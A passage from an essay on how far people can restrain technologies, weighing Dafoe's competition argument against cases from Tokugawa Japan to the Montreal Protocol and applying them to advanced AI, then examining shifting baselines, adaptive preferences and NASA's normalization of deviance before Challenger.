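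The fourth premise and Butler's call to destroy every machine both prove less than they seem to, because both concern switching everything off at once, which is hardly ever the correction people need. A city can't do without electricity for a month, but it can close one power station if it has another. How much a dependence limits people's control depends on whether they can replace the parts one at a time, and at what cost. If all the parts come from one maker or fail together, Kaczynski's picture is much closer to the truth.

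Joy proposed relinquishment, an agreement to give up research into the most dangerous technologies. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied how organisations use technology, replied in the same year that Joy had left society out of his forecast. They pointed to genetically modified food, which had looked unstoppable until consumers and governments began to resist it. This is a good example against inevitability, but the technology was still new and people could buy alternatives. Kaczynski's passage is about a stage at which there would be no alternatives.

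Kaczynski also described a second possibility, which readers quote less often. People might keep control of the machines, but unequally. Ordinary people would run their own cars and personal computers, while only a small elite would control the large systems and be able to switch them off. That elite would no longer need anyone else's labour.

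## Competition between states and the technologies restrained since 1945

Butler never explained why people would keep building machines if they disliked where this was leading. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe offered an explanation, which is probably the strongest general argument that human control over technology is limited. He argued that nothing forces a society to adopt a technology, but societies that adopt it outcompete those that do not. If he is right, the main effect of a government stopping a useful technology at home is that someone else gets it first. Since 1945, though, people have held back several technologies that someone wanted.

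### Pushed through the open door

Dafoe wrote a doctoral thesis on technological determinism and later went to work on safety and governance at Google DeepMind, one of the companies competing to build advanced AI. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, he takes up an old saying of determinism's opponents, that technology merely opens a door. Dafoe accepts this and adds that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Laid out in steps, the argument is:

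1. People can ignore a new technology or use it in many ways, and some of those ways make a group richer or stronger in war.
2. Where there are many groups, at least one will probably choose such a use.
3. Groups need resources to survive and spread, and they compete for them. Peace may last for decades or centuries, but for most of history a war with some neighbour came eventually.
4. The group with the advantage gains at the expense of the others, who must copy it or lose their resources to it.
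5. In the long run, the societies that remain will mostly use the technology in the way that gives an advantage, whatever their members would have preferred.

Wars are rare, so someone studying a single town or laboratory would hardly ever see this happening. Dafoe answers that people act on defeats they have only imagined. A government can reform its army without first losing a war, just as aircraft designers can test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for planes to crash. But he admits that this makes the argument harder to test. When a state buys a weapon in peacetime, the purchase looks the same whether the motive was fear of rivals or a cult of military greatness, so historians can disagree about which it was.

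Dafoe thinks much of the disagreement between determinists and historians of the bicycle comes from the different scales at which they study technology. People who study a single design closely see others arguing and making choices, while people who study centuries see trends that nobody chose. He compares the close-up historians to scientists who explain waves by wind and thrown rocks and dismiss a colleague for noticing that the water also rises and falls with the Moon.

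The argument holds only if the losers of the competition lose something serious, the technology makes a real difference to who wins, and the rivals are within reach. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and doesn't plan its cities for fear of a French invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot, though he thinks a warning about falling behind an adversary still moves most governments.

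He also took an example from Thomas Hughes, in which Britain kept small local power stations, which suited its taste for local self-government, until the Second World War made them too expensive. The dates don't quite fit, since Parliament ordered a national grid in 1926 and most of it was running by the mid-1930s. Cost seems to have been enough to bring about the change without the war, which supports the economic half of the theory better than the military half.

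Step 4 also assumes that the rivals cannot agree to hold back and that nobody can make them. Dafoe doesn't think this is always so. Later in the interview, he says that if humanity could coordinate globally, it could deploy AI only as far as was safe.

### Japan before and after Perry

To test the theory, Dafoe looked for a society that had resisted competitive pressure. He chose Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed it from 1603 to 1868. In his account, they gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country had lost the skill.

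Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived in Japan with four warships on 8 July 1853 (Naval History and Heritage Command, *Commodore Perry and the Opening of Japan*). Two of them were steamers that could move against the wind. He moved his ships closer to Tokyo as a show of force before leaving, and came back in March 1854 with nine (*Prologue Magazine*, US National Archives). The Japanese then signed a treaty that opened two ports to shipwrecked sailors and ships needing supplies. Within fifteen years the shogunate had fallen, and a new government was sending people abroad to learn everything they could about Western industry.

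The story that Japan gave up guns is badly exaggerated. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) traces its popularity to a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, and reports that Japanese historians have dismissed it for lack of evidence. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers owned more than 1,000 guns and the warriors only 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and 586 by 1836. The villagers used them mainly against boar, deer and other animals. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) also describes guns as tools or ceremonial objects, depending on who owned them.

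Japan's shoguns restricted gunmaking. In 1607 they made one town the only authorised centre, and they later paid its smiths a stipend whether or not they produced anything. In Sakai, another gunmaking town, output fell from nearly 3,900 guns in 1653 to about 500 a year or fewer by 1700. Japan kept its guns but stopped improving them. Flintlocks had arrived by 1643, but hardly anyone adopted them.

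The shoguns wanted to keep arms from lords they distrusted, whose wives and heirs they held hostage in the capital, and they did not consult the villagers. This history fits Dafoe's mechanism at least as well as the legend of a people renouncing a weapon. Innovation slowed once a single ruler had ended the competition between the lords, and it resumed when a competitor arrived from outside. Restraint lasted more than two centuries because one authority controlled the lords and the sea kept foreign rivals away. Wiblin remarks that Japan would have had nothing like this freedom on the steppes of Asia.

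Perry's advantage over Japan in 1853 was in steam engines and naval artillery, which were products of an industrial economy, so more muskets would not have helped Japan. A country can do without a particular weapon more easily than it can do without the industrial economy needed to make it.

Enomoto's account describes another kind of restraint, on how people used guns, which the legend obscures. Lords and villagers both kept guns but informally agreed not to fire on each other. Villagers sometimes brought guns to a protest, but they fired them as signals.

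Critics say that talk of forces like these deprives citizens of agency. In reply, Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that groups that want to change history are badly served by a naive model of what is possible, and that they should put their effort where it will last rather than where the system will push back just as hard. His employer has an interest in people believing that nobody can stop AI, but he published the theory years before he joined the company. The advice is sound, but following it requires knowing where the pushback is weak, and the best available evidence is the record of what people have managed to restrain.

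### Nuclear weapons

On 21 March 1963, a reporter asked President John F. Kennedy about the prospects for a nuclear test ban, citing years of failure and a stalemate in the talks (*The President's News Conference*, Kennedy, 1963). *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) quotes Kennedy as "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Kennedy then raised the possible figure to 25. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

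Kennedy was describing what might happen without agreements, and agreements followed. Some of the scientists who worked on the bomb had warned of an arms race before anyone used it. Fallout from nuclear tests later drew in the wider public. From 1958, volunteers in St Louis collected some 300,000 children's milk teeth, and researchers found rising amounts of radioactive strontium in them. In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Ireland had meanwhile been pressing the United Nations to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, 25 years after Hiroshima. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections.

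The spread of nuclear weapons was easier to limit because making the material for a bomb takes large plants that inspectors and satellites have a fair chance of finding. It also helped that the Americans and Soviets, though rivals in almost everything, both opposed having more nuclear powers. American protection gave West Germany and Japan something close to a substitute for a bomb of their own, and both became rich without one, which is not what step 4 would lead us to expect. Ukraine handed over the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in exchange for assurances about its borders, but Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Whether keeping the warheads would have prevented this is uncertain, because Moscow controlled the launch codes.

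States have mainly restrained the spread and use of nuclear weapons. No state has detonated one in war since August 1945, but South Africa is the only state that has built its own and then given them up. The world's stock rose to about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has since fallen to about 12,000.

The limits on the largest nuclear arsenals lapsed in February 2026, when New START ended. The treaty had held the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026) reports that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. China has resisted, and Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) links this to China's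 smaller arsenal.

The three presidents met in Shenzhen in November. According to Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that talks are planned, but talks about risk fall well short of a limit on warheads.

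### Biological weapons

The United States began developing biological weapons in 1943, and President Richard Nixon renounced them in November 1969. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had spent years telling officials that the programme was a mistake. He argued that a country with nuclear weapons gained little from biological ones, and that by perfecting them it would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on the same scale. Military planners also had doubts about a weapon that took days to work and might drift with the wind. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, stockpiling or possessing such weapons, took effect in 1975.

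The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. The government blamed tainted meat, and for some years even the biologist Matthew Meselson found this plausible, though he later led the investigation that disproved it. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when one of its senior scientists defected to Britain.

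The Soviet Union broke its promise with a massive programme, and for well over a decade nobody outside the country could prove it. The programme brought it no visible benefit, and the countries that had kept their promise suffered no identifiable loss from it. Dafoe's mechanism requires a real advantage, because an imagined one is enough to make a state cheat but doesn't make the honest states lose.

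### Lead and ozone

The geochemist Clair Patterson renewed the challenge to leaded petrol that had begun with warnings in the 1920s. He had been trying to measure the age of the Earth and kept finding lead contaminating his samples. In 1965, he argued that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. Robert Kehoe, the lead industry's main medical adviser, had long maintained that some lead in the body was normal, and could point out that everybody he tested had it. Patterson replied that this showed only what was typical. He went on to measure lead in old Greenland ice to find out what was natural.

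Efforts to reduce smog gave the decisive push against leaded petrol. After the Clean Air Act of 1970, American carmakers fitted catalytic converters to most new cars, starting with the 1975 models. Lead ruins a converter, so filling stations had to stock unleaded petrol. Refiners could replace the lead by processing the fuel differently, at a modest cost. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters. Poorer countries took longer to stop using leaded petrol, and in 2010 the last firm making the additive on a large scale pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying it. Sales of leaded petrol for cars did not end worldwide until 2021, 97 years after the poisonings at the American plants that made the additive.

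Protecting the ozone layer took far less time. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this, but many Americans gave up spray cans, and their government banned CFCs in most of them in 1978. In 1985, British scientists in Antarctica reported that springtime ozone above them had fallen by about a third. An American satellite had been recording the same low values, but the processing software had flagged them as probable errors.

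Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 13 years after the first paper linking chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to ozone loss and before scientists had settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The treaty first required a cut of about half in CFCs, and later amendments required a near-total phase-out. Members may not trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and rich members pay poorer ones to convert their factories. Every member of the United Nations has joined.

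Someone broke the Montreal Protocol's ban on CFC-11, a gas that depletes the ozone layer. In 2018, researchers found that emissions of the gas had been rising for several years, and later research traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level in the 2060s.

### Altered genes

In 1971, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked laboratories everywhere to pause certain work with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and as far as anyone knows, all of them did.

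About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most research on recombinant DNA, with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. For some experiments, they required bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The American government issued rules in 1976 and began to relax them within about three years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

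In this case, the people doing the work noticed the possible harm, argued about it and changed course in under four years, before anyone had been hurt. But nobody had to give up the technology, and a few months' delay puts a laboratory at little disadvantage if its rivals are waiting too. The scientists also left biological weapons and the ethics of altering people off the agenda. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was not satisfied and stopped some of the research at Harvard for several months in 1976.

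Human cloning became a practical question in 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the only lamb born from 277 cloning attempts. Within a year, the Council of Europe opened for signature a treaty banning human cloning, and nobody has produced a verified human clone.

Germline editing, which alters an embryo's genes in ways that its descendants will inherit, has proved harder to prevent. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls. Other scientists condemned him within hours, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Several foreign researchers had known of his plans beforehand and had no obvious place to report them. Some told him not to go ahead, but none alerted anyone who could stop him. A third edited child was born in 2019. By late 2025, American start-ups were openly raising money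 to study embryo editing.

### Four factors

Four things seem to matter in these cases: whether the technology had a substitute, whether others could verify compliance, how many producers there were, and how much anyone could gain by carrying on while the rest stopped.

| Technology | Substitute | Verifiability | Producers | Advantage to a defector | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Partial: an ally's protection | Fairly good | Few | Large | Nine nuclear states, no general disarmament |
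| Biological weapons | Other weapons | Poor | Few at first, many possible | Small for a nuclear power | A ban, with large-scale Soviet cheating |
| Leaded petrol | Yes | Easy | Few makers of the additive | Small | An end to use in cars after 97 years |
| CFCs | Yes, after some development | Good | Few large ones | Small, because of trade limits | A near-total phase-out |
| Recombinant DNA | Safer methods | Moderate | Few laboratories in 1974 | A head start in research | A brief pause, then regulated use |
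| Human cloning and germline editing | Other fertility treatment, embryo testing | Poor until a birth | Many possible | Small so far | No known clones, three known edited children |

Six cases are too few to separate the effects of four factors, especially since nearly all the factors favoured restraint of leaded petrol and CFCs. But the cases suggest that people can change the factors. The substitute for CFCs, for example, was partly a result of the restraint. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, cut back its search for alternatives around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely, and resumed it when they looked likely.

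Dafoe mentions early work on substitutes as one way to steer technology, but doubts that it is often feasible, because somebody has to identify two workable paths and foresee where each leads. The negotiators at Montreal needed less foresight, because they limited the harmful product and left companies to find a replacement. Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments amended the treaty again in 2016. This supports Dafoe's point that foresight is difficult, and also shows the value of a treaty that its members can revise.

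When a technology has only a few producers, regulators can find them easily, but the producers can also organise easily. The few companies behind leaded petrol paid for most of the research on its safety for about forty years. What producers will sell after a technology is restricted may matter more than how many of them there are. DuPont could give up CFCs because it expected to sell the replacements, while the last maker of the lead additive had much more to lose.

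The Montreal Protocol was designed to reduce the gain from defecting, the factor that bears most directly on Dafoe's argument. A country that stayed outside could keep making CFCs but would lose much of its market. Steps 1 to 3 of the argument still held, since companies wanted the money and countries competed, but the treaty changed what competition rewarded. Nothing comparable exists for nuclear weapons, because no trade penalty is likely to outweigh a government's fear for its survival.

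### Which cases people count

This list is not a representative sample. People who think restraint is possible tend to cite the ozone treaty, and people who doubt it cite other cases. In 1899, delegates at The Hague banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years, and by 1915 German airships were bombing London. Among technologies since 1945, the main omission is the burning of fossil fuels. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, but global annual carbon dioxide emissions from those fuels are now more than 60% above their 1990 level. The difficulty was predictable from the four factors. Emissions are fairly easy to estimate, but substitutes cost more for decades, producers are spread around the world, and a country that cuts its own use bears the full cost while sharing the benefit with every other country.

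Whether a technology seems to have been controlled also depends on when the judgment is made. In 1965, leaded petrol, since phased out for road vehicles, would have looked like a plain failure of control. Nuclear weapons are the best-known success of control in the last eighty years, but a single nuclear war would make them the worst failure of control in history.

A sceptic can go further and argue that people restrained only what they didn't much want. Much of the evidence supports this. Nixon gave up a weapon that his planners had little use for, few people want to be cloned, and the pause on recombinant DNA ended once scientists thought the work was safe enough to pursue. CFCs are a partial counterexample because refrigeration depended on them, though people wanted cold food and didn't care about the gas itself. Dafoe's theory never predicted that competition would defeat restraint where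 the advantage was small, so these cases can't count against it. Nuclear weapons are the one hard test, and the result is mixed. Most states that could have built them did not, in large part because the few that did used threats, alliances and inspections to keep the number down. Much of the restraint therefore came from armed powers that did not intend to disarm, as in Tokugawa Japan.

Advanced AI does poorly on most of the four factors. Narrower systems can replace it for particular jobs, but not for a government or company that wants a system able to do nearly any job. Verification is partly possible because training the largest models takes specialised chips and data centres that use a great deal of electricity. It gets much harder once a model exists, since anyone who obtains a copy can run it on far less equipment, and better methods reduce the computing power that the next developer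 needs. The most favourable factor is the small number of companies that build the most capable systems, though the history of leaded petrol is a reason not to rely on it too heavily. The advantage to a defector looks large in both trade and war, and developers' voluntary commitments do little to reduce it. AI is also more like electricity than like anything in the table. It makes a country stronger through thousands of ordinary uses, so a ban on AI weapons alone would leave most of the competitive pressure in place. Restraint is more promising for narrower targets, such as training runs above a certain size or particular dangerous abilities. Other countries could check compliance with such limits, and a developer that complied could still sell nearly everything else.

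## How people come to accept worse conditions

Clair Patterson needed old Greenland ice to show that typical lead levels were not natural. People seldom have such a record when they judge their own conditions, so the acceptance argument depends on what they use instead. Philosophers, ecologists and sociologists have described several ways people come to put up with a decline. Someone may stop wanting what is out of reach, never learn that things used to be better, or work in an organisation that approves one small breach of its rules after another. It matters which of these is happening, because a history book may help people who don't know about the past but does little for people who know and have stopped minding.

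### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach a bunch of grapes decides that they were sour anyway. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster used this story to explain adaptive preference in *Sour Grapes* (1983). He was criticizing economists and utilitarian philosophers, who often judge an arrangement by how far it satisfies people's wants. By that measure, a fence around the vineyard does the fox no harm, since he doesn't want the grapes. Elster objected that the fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he couldn't have them, so we can't use his wants to judge whether the fence is fair.

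People can also come to want less in ways that Elster did not count as adaptive preference. A Stoic who trains himself not to care about wealth changes his wants on purpose. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country and now prefers the country has learned from experience, and will probably still prefer it when a flat in the city becomes available. The fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour changes his wants without choosing to or noticing, because wanting something unattainable is unpleasant. Nobody steers his wants, as organisations steer people's wants in Winner's reverse adaptation. He would presumably change his mind if he could reach the grapes. One test for adaptive preference is therefore to restore the missing option and see whether people take it, though this may be impossible if a society has dismantled the alternative.

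In 1944, the year after a famine killed at least two million people in Bengal, investigators near Calcutta asked widows and widowers about their health. The economist Amartya Sen found in the results that 48.5% of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did. Widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal, so they were unlikely to be that much healthier. Sen later pointed out that people in Kerala, who lived longest and had the most schooling of any Indian state, also reported far more illness than people in Bihar, who died much younger.

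These figures show that complaints are a poor measure of how badly off people are, but not that the widows had stopped wanting to be well. Some may not have recognised their symptoms as illness, and others may have seen no point in complaining to a stranger conducting a survey.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum came closer to Elster's test in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes severely malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable clean water. Before a government education programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this, because they knew no other way to live. Afterwards they began pressing local officials for clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker. Their wants changed once they had heard of an alternative and had someone they could ask for it. But Nussbaum met them after the programme had begun, so her account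 of their earlier feelings relies on memory. Her account also fits a simpler explanation, that nobody had told the women such things were possible.

The philosopher Serene Khader warns in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) against concluding that deprived people have no will of their own. A woman who serves her husband and sons first and eats what is left may know that she needs more food, but need her husband's goodwill even more because she has no income. An outsider could wrongly conclude that she doesn't value her own health. Khader would still call her situation bad, and she thinks outsiders can have good reason to try to change it. But she wants them to ask the woman why she lives as she does and to let her help decide what should change. Lessons in self-respect may be useless to her if her problem is a lack of money.

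Khader's point matters here because people who are content and people who are making the best of bad conditions can give the same answers in a survey, but would behave very differently if objecting became safer. The economist Timur Kuran used this difference to explain why the communist governments of eastern Europe fell so quickly in 1989. Many citizens had hidden their discontent, each thinking that few others shared it, and once some protested openly, the rest joined them within weeks. People in such a society can still notice a problem but can't contest it, which is easier to recover from than no longer noticing it.

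### Baselines that move

In 1995, the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly wrote a one-page essay about a mistake his colleagues were making. Each generation of fisheries scientists used the fish stocks at the start of its career as the baseline for measuring later losses. The next generation began with smaller stocks and did the same. Pauly called this the shifting baseline syndrome and described the result as "a gradual accommodation of the creeping disappearance of resource species" (quoted in the magazine Pacific Standard).

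Pauly's colleagues had more data on fish than almost anyone, but they had no method for using anecdotes as evidence. One colleague's grandfather, who fished in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden, in the 1920s, used to complain about bluefin tuna getting tangled in his mackerel nets. By the 1990s there were no tuna there, and a young scientist would not have learned from the usual statistics that anything was missing.

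The choice of baseline can make a loss look like a success. Pacific Standard gives the example of the whooping crane. Only about 20 were left in the United States in the 1940s, and conservationists celebrate the population's recovery to about 600. But there were an estimated 1,500 in the late 1800s, and many more before people began to disturb their habitats.

A baseline shifts in this way only if people don't know the earlier state, the change is slow, and each generation takes its own experience as the standard. The University of Nottingham's *Shifting Baseline Syndrome* takes these conditions from the Dutch ecologist Frans Vera. Pauly's remedy was to make better use of old accounts so that people would know the earlier state.

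The psychologist Peter Kahn doubts that this is enough, because he thinks people form their idea of normal nature in early childhood. For *Environmental Views and Values of Children in an Inner-City Black Community* (1995), he and Batya Friedman interviewed 72 children in the first, third and fifth grades in a poor part of Houston, Texas. Most thought it was morally wrong to pollute a waterway. Kahn recalls in *Environmental Amnesia* that about two-thirds said they knew about air and water pollution, and many could explain it well. But only one-third thought Houston had either, although it was one of the most polluted cities in the country and often smelled of oil refineries. Kahn thinks this was because the children had hardly ever been anywhere cleaner to compare it with.

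That reading is plausible, but the interviews cannot confirm it. Kahn and Friedman did not compare these children with their parents or with children who had moved to Houston from somewhere cleaner. A seven-year-old may also think of pollution as something on television, not in their own city. Nobody interviewed the children again as adults. In *Reflections on: The Importance of Children Interacting with Big Nature* (2026), Kahn calls the evidence for childhood baselines "still modest" but says it is consistent across cultures. He also maintains that such baselines are harder to correct than the ones Pauly described. To show that, a study would have to give people with different childhoods an accurate history and compare how far they changed their minds.

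### Forgetting and being replaced

A society's reference point could shift in two ways. One is what ecologists call generational amnesia, in which older people die and younger people who never saw the earlier conditions replace them. The other is personal amnesia, in which people who did see the earlier conditions come to believe that things were always as they are now. Personal amnesia would be worse for human control, because it could happen within a few years and because older people could not correct the mistake if they had forgotten too.

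In 2009, Sarah Papworth and colleagues distinguished generational amnesia from personal amnesia. They argued that a real test needs independent records, since old and young people's accounts could also differ because old people misremember. They asked 50 people in a Yorkshire village about past and present local birds and compared the answers with data on bird numbers. They found generational amnesia, and also a few people with personal amnesia, who had lived through the change but reported none. The sample was too small and local to show how common either is. Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* quotes the team's warning that time can warp memories, which are no substitute for long-term monitoring.

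Since then the evidence for a gap between generations has grown. In *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, Soga and Gaston (2024) reviewed 73 studies from 30 countries, with 77 measures of how people of different ages saw their environment. They could classify the direction of 64 measures, and in 55 of those (86%) older people had the higher baseline or perceived more decline. One of the fishing studies, *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*, found that in Arraial do Cabo, on the Brazilian coast, 73% of the older fishermen who used beach nets said that people had overfished one kind of shark, whereas beginners believed it was naturally rare there.

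Soga and Gaston acknowledge several weaknesses in their method. They counted the direction of each result but ignored its size and statistical significance. About 80% of the measures came from people such as fishers and farmers, and studies of fisheries that found no gap may not have been published. Every study also questioned people of different ages at a single time rather than following the same people for years, so nobody can tell from this evidence how fast a whole population's baseline changes.

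The review also left out studies that measured only people's support for environmental action. It therefore supports the second premise of the acceptance argument, that people take their reference point from what they have known, but provides no evidence on the fifth, that they will not contest what they do not see. For example, a young fisherman who has never seen a shark may want to protect the sea as much as his grandfather does.

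Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020) tested that link in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, using online questionnaires about ten British bird species. Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020) reports the results for the three species in most trouble. Older people knew more about the decline of the house sparrow and the tree pipit, and were also more likely to support action to conserve them. The magazine reports no such link for the third species, the cuckoo. Older people may care more about sparrows for other reasons, such as having more time to watch them.

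A year later, three members of the same team looked for the effect among managers of British nature reserves. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?* (Jones, Turvey and Papworth, 2021) compared managers with more and less experience and found no significant difference in how many birds they thought a reserve had, could have or should have. The differences were too small to matter in practice, even if a larger sample had made them statistically significant. One likely reason is that reserve managers work with written counts and targets, so new managers don't have to rely on memory. The fisheries scientists Pauly described also had written data, but it often began only after heavy fishing had started.

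The most detailed recent test also found that how long people had known a place predicted their knowledge of its past better than their age did. *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* (Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2025) studied Qunli, a new district of the Chinese city of Harbin, where builders had replaced farms and fishponds with housing and the authorities had later restored wetlands. The nearby river had 79 species of fish in the 1970s, 34 in 2000 and 64 in 2020. Most of the 1,018 people who answered an online survey correctly judged how the green space, the water and the fish had changed. Age made no significant difference once the researchers allowed for how long people had known the place. Other things being equal, people who had known it ten years longer got nearly a fifth more of the 14 questions right. Education also helped, and people who got their information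 from state television knew less about the past.

The encouraging result in Harbin is weaker than it looks. Respondents tended to answer that everything had improved, which had been true since about 2009, so an optimist with no knowledge would have scored well. The study also had to treat official figures as accurate. The finding about age is still useful. If what matters is how long people have known their surroundings, a society where people often move house or change jobs could lose its reference points much faster than one generation replaces another.

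### Smaller fish at the same price

The ecologist Loren McClenachan studied what people paid for, rather than what they said in surveys. In Key West, Florida, boats take tourists out for a day's fishing, and the crew hang the biggest fish on a board at the dock for photographs. *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys* compares pictures taken by a single photographer from 1956 to 1985 with ones McClenachan took at the same docks in 2007. She measured 1,275 fish against the height of the boards. The average weight of the fish fell from 19.9 kg in the late 1950s to 2.3 kg in 2007. The early pictures show mostly huge groupers, with heaps of smaller fish left on the ground because nobody thought them worth hanging up. By 2007, snappers about a foot long made up 72% of the trophies.

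Adjusted for inflation, the price of a trip stayed between $40 and $48 a day throughout the half-century, and the number of passengers did not fall between 1982 and 2006. McClenachan concludes that the customers' baseline had shifted.

The photographs are good evidence about the fish. Bans since the 1990s on catching two large species of grouper explain part of the decline, but it remains significant when those species are excluded. The fish are smaller mainly because the catch shifted to smaller species, though the sharks also shrank, from almost two metres to less than one. Commercial boats had already reduced the number of sharks in the 1930s and 1940s, before the 1956 photographs were taken.

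The evidence about the customers is much weaker. McClenachan did not interview them, and a steady price can have other causes. Many tourists are probably paying for sunshine and a day on a boat, and would pay the same if they caught nothing. Few of the passengers in 2007 can have fished there in 1957, so most had not lived through the change and got used to it. The effect on the fish is the same either way, because an industry that earns as much from small fish as from large ones has little reason to protect the large ones.

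### Unusual weather and the boiling frog

None of these studies could measure how fast a reference point moves within one life. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues did so in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (2019), using 2.18 billion Twitter posts written in the mainland United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the posts about weather in each county each week and compared the counts with how far the temperature was from the county's 1980s average for that week. People post more about weather when it is unusual for the place and season. The researchers then tested whether the same unusual temperature drew fewer posts in counties that had already had it for several years.

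It did, and quickly. A cold spell 3°C below the old average drew extra comment at first, but after about five years of such temperatures it drew none. Heat became unremarkable even faster, though the estimates for heat are less precise. The results fit a reference point that is a weighted average of the temperatures from two to eight years earlier:

reference point = w₂ × (temperature 2 years ago) + … + w₈ × (temperature 8 years ago)

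The weights w add up to 1 and are largest for two to four years back. The 1980s no longer counted at all, even though many of the people posting could remember them.

Moore and colleagues also asked whether people had stopped minding. They used software to score how cheerful or gloomy the wording was in posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts gloomier, even after five to ten years of exposure. The reference point in these counties had moved, so the temperatures no longer surprised people, but unlike Elster's fox, they had not stopped minding.

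The researchers call this a "boiling frog" effect, after the story that a frog in slowly heated water will sit there until it dies. They add that the story is apocryphal, and Obradovich and Moore titled a later essay *The data is in. Frogs don't boil. But we might*. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that a healthy frog in water he was heating grew restless at about 25°C and tried to get out, while a frog whose brain he had removed stayed put. A few other experimenters of the time reported that frogs stayed still if the water was heated very slowly, but the zoologist Victor Hutchison, who spent his career measuring the temperatures amphibians can tolerate, called the legend entirely incorrect. When he warmed the water by about one degree a minute, the frog became more and more active and escaped if it could. The story also says that a frog dropped into boiling water will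 jump out, which is wrong too, because the frog would probably die before it could jump.

The study of Twitter posts also has limits. It compared counties with different recent weather rather than following individuals, some of whom will have moved. It covers ordinary temperatures, and Moore and colleagues expect people to keep noticing floods, fires and storms. The most important limit is that people can stop remarking on the heat and still worry about the climate. Surveys by Yale and George Mason universities found that the share of Americans who think global warming is happening rose from under two-thirds in 2014 to about 70% a decade later. Those Americans had information from temperature records, scientists and newspapers as well as their own experience of the weather.

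### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan asked why NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* on 28 January 1986, when its engineers had known for years about the fault that destroyed it. The people she studied had excellent written records and consulted them constantly. The fault was in the two rocket boosters, which Morton Thiokol built in sections. A pair of rubber rings sealed each joint between sections, the second as a backup for the first. The designers intended that hot gas would never damage either ring.

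Vaughan found the same sequence repeating. A warning sign appeared, officials acknowledged it, engineers investigated, and a formal review concluded that the risk was acceptable. Then the shuttle flew and came back safely. She called the process the normalization of deviance. Its main stages were these:

1. In 1977, tests showed that the pressure at ignition opened the joint slightly, when the design had assumed that it would close. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol disagreed about how much this mattered. They made some changes and decided that the rings would hold.
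2. In November 1981, after the second shuttle flight, technicians found that gas had eaten 1.3 mm into one ring. Engineers traced this to holes in the protective putty. Their tests showed that a ring with nearly twice the damage would still seal, so they had a safety margin and accepted the flaw.
3. At the end of 1982, NASA stopped counting the second ring as a dependable backup. Its rules required a backup, so officials signed a waiver. When more damage appeared in 1984, it was within the tested margin, and reviewers treated it as an acceptable risk.
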